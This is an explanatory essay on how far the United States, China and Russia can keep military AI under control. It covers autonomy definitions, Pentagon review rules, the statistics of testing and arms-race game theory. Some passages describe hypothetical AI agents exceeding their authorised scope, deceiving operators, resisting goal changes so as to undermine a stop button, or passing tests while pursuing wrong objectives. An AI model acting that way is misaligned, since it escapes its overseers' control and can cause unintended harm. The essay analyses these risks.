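# Can the United States, China and Russia Keep Military AI Under Control?

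## Military AI and the ways control over it can be lost

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence, cyber operations, planning or command. It includes both commercial models that a defence ministry licenses and software that contractors write for a single weapon. The United States, China and Russia all develop military AI and have nuclear weapons, so a failure of control could have consequences far beyond the battlefield where it began. Much more is public about American systems and rules than about Chinese or Russian ones, and most of the terms used to discuss military AI are also American.

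### Where armed forces use AI

In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence called the drone autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target when jamming has cut its radio link to any operator. This evidence comes from the side the drone attacks and leaves room for doubt. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says in one place that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

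Further from the front, software helps staff officers choose what to attack. The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. Maven is a decision-support system, so it offers targets and assessments, and a person decides. Bondar and Mande think the distinction between such software and a weapon is becoming less clear. Once a program fuses the sensor data, assigns the targets and times the strike, they argue, the lethal decision happens in the program rather than in the drone, and the rules for autonomous weapons should cover it.

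Cyber operations are the third use. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven computers searched for flaws in unfamiliar software, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals', with no human help. Engineers had written those computers' programs for the purpose. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task without approval of each step, can attempt similar work from an instruction in plain English.

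Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI plays a supporting role in this system, for example in early warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects that rise above the horizon, and a program that combines the two sets of data can give duty officers an estimate of whether an attack is under way. The program does not launch weapons, but its estimate affects what a president is told in the few minutes available for a decision. How far any of the three governments has adopted such tools is mostly secret.

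### Automation, autonomy and agency

Automation means a machine carries out steps someone fixed in advance, as a sprinkler opens at a set temperature. Autonomy begins when the machine makes a decision that a person would otherwise have made, such as which of four approaching boats to shoot at. Agency adds planning, in that an agent receives a goal, works out its own steps, and tries another route when one fails.

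The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition depends on the person's role, however clever the machine is. Just Security points out that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could attack enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) that drafts a target list for a colonel does not qualify. In June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording is best read as a baseline.

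### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, treats the difference between "on" and "out" as a matter of degree, because many systems that formally allow oversight act faster than any overseer can.

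The loop terms correspond poorly to the Pentagon's categories. The Pentagon's term for a weapon with a human in the loop is roughly "semi-autonomous", while it classes a weapon with a human on the loop as a type of autonomous weapon, "operator-supervised". *Warfare* instead calls on-the-loop systems "semi-autonomous". Two officials could therefore agree to ban "fully autonomous" weapons but mean different weapons.

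Approval can also be looser than "in the loop" suggests. The American directive lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, without picking out each vehicle. Just Security describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a lone tank somewhere in the area.

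*Humanwashing* (2026) traces the loop metaphor to an engineering diagram in which a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves things) form a circuit, and an outer circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. Later writers also used "loop" for a mere flow of information to the person, who can then see everything but be unable to change any of it.

### Seventeen seconds at sea

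The Phalanx gun shows how well each arrangement works in practice. American warships carry this radar-guided 20-millimetre gun as a last defence against missiles, and the U.S. Navy says it can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, then assess whether it has destroyed them. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely fired one at a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of it in the Red Sea, as a defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

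Published figures give a rough idea of such an engagement, though they don't show what happened in that one. StrategyPage's *Phalanx Gets Sharp Eyes* (2008), a short item on a military news site, puts the radar's range at about 5,000 metres and the gun's effective range at about 2,000. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying at nine-tenths of the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so it would hit the ship just under 17 seconds after coming within radar range.

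| Time and distance | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, 5,000 m | The screen shows a track and a request for permission to fire | The screen shows a track that the gun will fire on | The gun tracks; nobody has a part to play |
| 5 s, 3,500 m | The operator can check the track, then approve or refuse | The operator can check the track and order the gun to hold | No change |
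| 10 s, 2,000 m | The gun fires only if the operator has approved | The gun fires unless the operator has stopped it | The gun fires |
| 13 s, 1,100 m | A late approval still counts, with three seconds of fire lost | A late veto stops the gun after some 225 rounds | The gun keeps firing |
| 17 s, 0 m | Impact, if nothing has hit the missile | The same | The same |

Operators in the loop and on the loop have the same screen and the same ten seconds before the gun can usefully fire, but doing nothing has different results. If the operator freezes, a gun that needs approval doesn't fire and the ship may be lost, while a gun that fires unless stopped shoots at whatever is out there, which might be a friendly aircraft on the wrong approach.

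A faster missile, flying at twice the speed of sound, shortens the whole sequence to a little over seven seconds and comes within range of the gun after four to five. Requiring a person to approve each shot then endangers the ship, and a right of veto is of little use to someone who has barely read the screen. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy, describes this class of weapon as made to respond automatically, faster than a human can react.

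Most of the human control therefore comes earlier. In *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, Whitely (2001) explains that before a fight, a ship's officers enter "doctrine" into its self-defence system to set when it may engage semi-automatically and when automatically. In Whitely's fictional example, a night battle of under five minutes, the officers evaluate the targets, engage them in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last kills. Drones offer the same choice between modes. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call, according to Just Security. That limit depends on settings and standing orders, which an outsider could not determine by inspecting the airframe.

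### What control consists of

To control a weapon, a person has to know what it will do, including which tracks it will treat as hostile and what can fool its radar. The person also needs a way to stop it and enough time to do so after seeing a mistake coming. None of these is much use alone. For example, a Phalanx operator facing a supersonic missile has a stop button but little time to use it.

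Arms control talks often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) gives the phrase's two premises, which are that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, is not exercising meaningful control. How much knowledge and time the person needs is still unsettled. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting.

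Some military writers consider the requirement for human control self-defeating. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says it seems paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit what they can do to meet that requirement. The objection has force for a drone that must work beyond radio contact, but less for a ship's gun, where officers can exercise a good deal of judgment beforehand without slowing the response.

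Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control much more generally, as the ability to "set and get goals". The goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and the controller must be able to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a lottery win, unless they can cheat. They name four requirements for control. First, whoever is in charge, whether a person or a government, must be able to set goals and change them later. Second, they need a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, they need "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in the surroundings. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks this, however powerful the boiler. Finally, the goals of the subordinate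 parts must fit the goals of the whole.

The requirements of knowing, stopping and having time relate mostly to the control loop and to requisite variety. The other two involve a problem that is hard for a weapon's operator to see. A government could have a working stop button on every weapon it owns and still no longer be able to change the aim of the war in which it is using them.

Common usage is narrower and more dramatic. The International AI Safety Report describes general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for such models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents both definitions, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed many more and found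 them too diverse to yield one clear definition. The Safety Report and the EU code are concerned with people losing control of the AI, whereas Chin and colleagues mean that people lose control of what they were trying to achieve, even if the AI gains no control. In this sense, loss of control comes in degrees, can affect one level of an organisation but not another, and does not require anything close to superintelligence.

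That breadth is useful for thinking about armies, whose present systems are mostly mundane. But in war the enemy is trying to frustrate one's goals, so an ordinary defeat starts to look like a loss of control. Chin and colleagues also leave for further work game-theoretic situations, in which several parties' systems act on one another, and these may matter most between rival powers. A middle definition suits military use better, in which operators lose control when a system acts outside the limits they intended and they cannot correct it in time. This includes failures that involve no runaway machine, but excludes being outfought.

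### Four forms of loss

*Malfunction* is the most familiar way to lose control of military AI. The system fails to do what its designers intended, and the cause may lie outside the software. The Department of Defense's list of causes includes human error, coding faults, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The Department wants to prevent an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. It asks for an acceptable level of risk at which the weapon still does its job, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Someone must therefore judge how many errors are acceptable.

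*Approval as a formality* occurs when a person approves every attack, as the rules require, but has stopped judging. It can happen even when the machine has no fault. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should raise doubt. Another is the volume of proposals. If a targeting program sends an officer 80 proposals in an hour, the officer has 45 seconds for each and may know nothing about any of them except what the program supplies. The log will list 80 human decisions, though none may count as such under the second premise of meaningful human control.

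*Mutual escalation* can arise when two systems on opposing sides respond to each other. A harmless example occurred in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a book on the genetics of flies. One program kept its price about 27 per cent above the rival's, and the other kept its own a fraction of a per cent below. Both worked as intended, but the price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. No military case is publicly known, but one is easy to imagine. One navy's system might respond to a radar sweep with jamming, and the other's might classify the jamming as the start of an attack and ready its missiles. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through acts that nobody meant as escalation. A stop button helps less here than elsewhere because it halts only one side's system, at a moment when halting looks dangerous.

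*An agent acting against its operators' intent* is the newest form of loss of control, and the closest to what AI researchers usually mean by the term. The operators set a goal but not the method, and the agent chooses a method they would have forbidden. For instance, an agent ordered to probe a practice network might carry on into a real network connected to it. The cause may be a badly worded instruction or misalignment, where a model pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. A test that looks for broken parts can miss the problem, because it can occur when every part works. The EU's code lists deception and resistance to changes of goal among the ways the problem could arise, and an agent that behaved in these ways could undermine the stop button. The 2023 American directive offers little help because it exempts cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon,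 the areas where armed forces have the most obvious uses for agents.

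## The case that armed forces can keep AI under control

Armed forces have long experience with machines that kill people when they go wrong. They test the machines, train crews, set rules for their use and punish people who break the rules. Some former officials think these methods are enough for AI too. One is Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that developers need only prove that such a weapon "can be effectively and legally used, like any weapon system".

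### What commanders want

An army has reason to reject an erratic weapon even if it cares nothing for civilians or the law. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill its own side's troops, and it wastes a munition even when it kills nobody. Planners also need to know where a weapon will go, because they can't send infantry where it might mistake them for the enemy. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz said that possible changes to the Pentagon's rules worried him less because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability.

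Commanders' interest in predictable weapons is strongest when they suffer from the weapons' mistakes. If a targeting program misidentifies a house in a distant town, the officer who approved the strike may never find out. Commanders also have other goals that can conflict with predictability. Horowitz himself says the war in Ukraine showed that AI-enabled weapons are necessary, since jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones. A unit that loses most of its drones to jamming might gladly accept an autonomous model with a mediocre record.

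The argument that self-interest leads armies to control their AI should also hold for every army, but the US government doesn't believe it does. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump accuses America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum contains no evidence for this, but if it is true, self-interest alone is not enough to keep military AI under control.

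### The record of automatic defences

The Navy has deployed the Phalanx gun since 1980. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls it directly, and the operator turns on the automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track. He sees human judgment both in the commander's decision to use the gun to protect the ship and in the operator's decision to turn on the automatic mode. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers "mundane" equipment that has existed for decades, and warns against "chasing phantom concerns".

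Horowitz writes that sailors have used the Phalanx safely all that time, but gives no count of engagements or of hours in automatic mode. Other air defences have shot down aircraft by mistake, including friendly aircraft hit by Patriot batteries in 2003 and an Iranian airliner hit by the cruiser Vincennes in 1988. The Phalanx's task is also fairly easy, because few things other than missiles fly low and straight at a warship at 300 metres a second.

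Horowitz thinks some autonomous weapons would be harder to control than others. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works better the "cleaner" the battlefield. His first example is an air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target after launch. Nobody can call it back, but that is also true of some missiles already in service, and a commander and a pilot each make a decision before it is launched. A future robot aircraft with orders to shoot down enemy bombers is a harder case, and its commander would answer for the whole mission. The hardest case is an autonomous tank, which would meet such varied targets and surroundings that Horowitz expects it to need close oversight and a restricted mission. He also finds it easier to imagine software that recognises ships and planes than software that decides whether a particular person is a lawful target.

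### Bounding what a weapon can do

A commander can limit what a weapon does without being able to predict everything it will do. Suppose an army wants a drone to circle over a 20-kilometre square and attack any air-defence radar it finds. With enough fuel for 40 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone can fly at most 67 kilometres, and with one warhead it can attack only once. These limits hold even if the software fails. The edge of the square is a weaker limit, because keeping the drone inside it depends on navigation, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite signals.

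Limits on numbers matter as much. If each drone has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking the wrong target, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5 per cent with five drones and over 99 per cent with 500. A failure rate that is tolerable in a small, brief operation can therefore make an error almost certain in a mass attack. These limits also do more to contain physical damage than political damage, because a single missile fired at the wrong aircraft could start a crisis.

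### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Pentagon applies these ideas through Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, explains the current one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits.

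Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz says this means a human must make an informed decision before force is used, and stresses that it doesn't mean a human in the loop. He would drop the "loop" language because it implies continuous supervision, which even existing conventional weapons lack. The Department of Defense doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate, but it does require controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

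Under the procedure, officials would first classify the radar-hunting drone. It would count as autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of target, which is not a "specific target group" under the directive. If the operator had picked out three known radars, the drone would be semi-autonomous. A missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make its seeker likely to detect only the chosen targets. The same hardware can therefore fall into either class, depending on how crews intend to use it.

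Before formal development begins, three people must approve the drone: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further input. A test plan and a preliminary legal review must be ready. Horowitz emphasises that the directive does not restrict research and prototyping, which come before this point.

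The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers try to break in through the software, check that any AI is robust, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

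The drone then needs a second approval before troops can use it, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research in this review. The officials accepted plans in the first review, but now they require results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a system for detecting when changes in the drone's surroundings might cause it to fail. If the army later wants to use the drone to hunt trucks, which differ substantially from the approved targets, the drone must go through both reviews again.

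Many weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. These include semi-autonomous weapons, weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacking equipment, such as the Phalanx. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms or cyber tools at all. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz told reporters that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

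The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a bad weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report which found that, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Defense Department was still silent months later. The reviewers may have approved weapons in secret,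 or developers may have stayed within the exempt categories to avoid review.

### The 2026 dispute over the rules

The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by about 3 September, with yearly reviews after that. In early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz called an update sensible given the pace of the technology, but said everything depended on its substance. He also questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

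Some analysts defend the definitions themselves. As its title indicates, Just Security's July 2026 article favours an update over an overhaul. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* took much the same position before the 2023 revision, when the Pentagon was already using undefined terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems".

The confusion has lasted. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz, whose office wrote the current text, says that those words do not appear in it and that his colleagues left them out on purpose. Lawfare reports that before the revision some department leaders also thought the directive was stricter than it was, and treated the review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. This is a problem for the view that ordinary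 practice is enough, because it depends on officials knowing what the rules require.

Congress has argued less about the directive's definition than about what should follow from it. One bill before Congress in 2026 repeats the definition almost word for word. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would put the existing review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also require a means of stopping each weapon, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the weapon chose its targets. NOTUS objects that the draft doesn't spell out what human judgment would involve. That seems right, since the draft lists equipment a weapon must have but doesn't specify how much a person must know before using it.

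House members tried to address a different gap with a draft that would require guidelines for software that recommends targets or plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

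### How much testing can prove

The case for ordinary practice relies heavily on testing. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this rate is about 3/*n*.

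| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

If the system fails once during testing, the number of trials required rises from the 30,000 in the last row to about 47,000. If every trial destroyed a drone worth $100,000, 30,000 trials would cost $3 billion. Yet a system in constant use could reasonably be held to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, since a ship's computer that classified 200 radar tracks a day would still make a mistake every 50 days on average.

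The bound also assumes that the weapon will meet the same conditions in use as in the trials, but an enemy will try to change those conditions. Suppose a cheap transmitter fools the radar-hunting drone every time, but none of the 30,000 trials included one. An enemy who discovers this could put transmitters everywhere and raise the failure rate from under 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100 per cent. The bound is also less reliable if the trials repeat scenarios. If testers ran 100 scenarios 300 times each, and the drone behaves much the same way each time it meets the same scenario, the results are closer to 100 independent trials than 30,000, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent.

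Software updates weaken the evidence further, because the updated weapon differs slightly from the one that passed its tests. Repeating all the trials after every monthly update would take 1,000 trials a day. The Pentagon asks only for tests that critical safety features still work and extra trials of any new or revised operating state. It also wants engineers to be able to reprogram weapons rapidly, which helps them correct faults but makes earlier test results go out of date faster.

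Learned behaviour makes it harder to decide what to retest. When engineers write a program as explicit rules, they can list its operating states and test how it moves from one to another, which is how the directive organises tests after a change. They have no such list for the judgments of an image recogniser trained on examples. It can give different answers for two pictures that look the same to a person, so correctly identifying one tank in the snow is only weak evidence that it will identify the next one.

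Defenders of ordinary practice can fairly point out that nobody tests a tired gun crew 30,000 times. Horowitz asks that military AI carry the same minimal risk of error as other weapons. Narrow tasks also reduce the number of conditions that testers must cover, as with a gun that fires only at fast objects closing on a ship. Independent safeguards reduce the risk further. If a target recogniser and a separate location check each pass 300 trials without failure, testers can be at least 90 per cent confident that each fails less than once in 100 uses and that both fail together less than once in 10,000. This holds only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, unlike two cameras in the same fog.

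A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, including attacks by simulated enemies that learn. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulated world, so live trials have to establish how closely that world matches the real one.

Staged fielding partly overcomes that difficulty. A new system can first run alongside human operators, recording what it would have attacked while they make the decisions. At 200 decisions a day, it would record 30,000 under real conditions in five months, and commanders could then let it act alone in the simplest surroundings. But the software has to stay the same for long enough. A wartime manufacturer that changed its drone's program every two weeks would collect 2,800 decisions on each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 900.

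## The case that falling behind is the greater danger

Careful testing takes months, and some officials believe their armed forces can't spare them. Their view has support from the 1991 Gulf War, when faster delivery of a software fix would have saved lives. A timing error in the software of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, kept it from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. Engineers had already corrected the error, but congressional auditors later found that the new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

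### The memorandum of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary (Secretary of War under the Trump administration's naming), applied similar reasoning to AI in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he doesn't estimate either risk.

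Hegseth orders his staff to get the latest commercial models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. Officials must approach trade-offs in risk "as if we were at war". A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. That could include Directive 3000.09, which is a policy and not a law, though Hegseth doesn't mention it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but the monthly reports he wants on his leading projects focus on how fast those projects deploy and update.

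The noun "alignment" appears only once in the memorandum, without a definition. AI researchers use it to mean that a system pursues the objectives people intended, and CNAS reads Hegseth's sentence that way. It could also mean agreement among offices, since officials often call offices "aligned" when they have agreed on a plan. In his *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* three days later, Hegseth repeated the claim right after complaining about committee cycles that last months or years. Neither text settles whether he meant to accept machines that pursue the wrong aim or only incomplete agreement among offices. In the same speech, he defined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, which leaves out whether a system does what its operators intend.

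### The argument step by step

Hegseth asserts his conclusion more than he argues for it. A fuller argument starts from the claim that AI may decide wars. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. An army that needed a week to do the same would give its enemy time to move and hide.

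*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a slower danger. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, is scheduled to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, a rival might find a way to defeat such submarines sooner than the navy could modify them.

The gravest danger in this argument is AI that could make existing deterrents useless, but Hegseth's orders mostly concern adopting commercial models as they come out. Being six months late with targeting software is a handicap, whereas losing the protection that the submarine fleet provides could be fatal. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

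Advocates of speed also claim that rivals will not wait. Hegseth said the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". Leaders in Moscow and Beijing have expressed a similar fear of falling behind. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap, and said the country's military still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. Both statements predate today's models. They show that the fear is mutual, but not that either government has accepted less control in return for speed.

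Promises of restraint may not help if nobody can check them. Suppose the United States and China each promise that a person will approve every drone strike. The difference between a drone that asks permission and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. Cheating would give the United States an advantage if China kept its promise, and would keep it from falling behind if China cheated too. China faces the same choice, although both countries would prefer that neither cheated. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

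The argument ends with the claim that a country must accept some loss of control over its AI now to have more control later. A country level with its rival risks falling behind if it stops to repair a system that behaves strangely, but a country a year ahead can spend six months on repairs and still lead. The lead may even grow. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

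### Whether a lead buys time

A leading country that spends six months on safety has to believe that its lead is longer than that. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, though unreleased models could make the true gap longer or shorter. If American officials estimate their lead at one to five months, they can spend only one month on safety and be sure of staying ahead. They might not spend even that if they thought China could steal the model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say China would very likely succeed if it tried. The fear of losing, which justifies the race, therefore also discourages the leading country from slowing down.

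Hegseth's memorandum fits this pattern. He writes that the United States already leads in military AI and must build on its lead, but he doesn't propose to use any of that lead for safety. A race "for the foreseeable future" has no date after which the leader could relax. His 30-day target also leaves little time for trials long enough to reveal rare failures, and the trial results would start to go out of date when the next model arrived.

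The American nuclear monopoly is a rough historical test of whether a lead can produce an arms control agreement. It lasted from 1945 to 1949, a much longer lead than anyone now has in AI. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international system of control and inspection was in place, but the Soviet Union refused, and the two countries had still reached no agreement when it tested its own bomb in 1949.

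### When the leader loses control

People who argue for fielding military AI quickly consider accidents with their own systems a smaller danger than defeat by an enemy. But the state that fields the systems is the first to suffer those accidents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of a deterrence system that mistakes ambiguous signals for threats and escalates faster than people can follow.

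The harm may also grow as models improve. An unreliable system usually gets safer as it becomes more capable, but CNAS points out that a targeting system that has learned to pursue the wrong things gets better at finding them. It may also pass its tests, because the wrong objective can produce correct behaviour until conditions change. CNAS nevertheless calls the urgency of American policy appropriate. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes measuring success by how much of AI's benefit remains after the harm from accidents and misuse is subtracted, rather than by speed.

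The problem is most severe for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race for superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be a disaster for the owner too. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below are invented to show the difference, and higher is better.

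| What the two states do | One state's score if losing control is a small risk | Its score if losing control could ruin both |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Racing scores higher whatever the rival does when losing control is a small risk. But if losing control could ruin both states, holding back scores higher as long as the rival holds back too. If the rival does so with probability *q*, a state averages 3*q* by holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, by racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. A state in this position races because it distrusts its rival, so a reliable way to check on the rival could change its decision.

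*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion for a state that expects its rival to race regardless. It starts with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives. Suppose a first strike requires an investment *I*, succeeds with probability *p*, and brings destruction *D* if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. With *I* at 10, *p* at 0.5 and *D* at 1,000, that threshold is 1,020.

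In a race for AI that would let the winner dominate everyone, waiting does not protect a country, because a rival who loses control ruins both sides. If the chance of ruin is the same whether or not the country races, *D* cancels out of the comparison, the threshold falls to only 20 (*I*/*p*), and fear of disaster gives neither side a reason to hold back. But a second racer probably adds to the danger, since both sides hurry more. If the chance of ruin were 50 per cent with two racers and 40 per cent with one, the threshold would rise to 220. The argument that "they will do it anyway" is therefore weaker than it looks whenever one side's restraint makes the other side's work safer.

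### Deterrence by sabotage

A lead that gives one country time to make its AI safe may look to other countries like a threat to their survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a strategy on this problem. They expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

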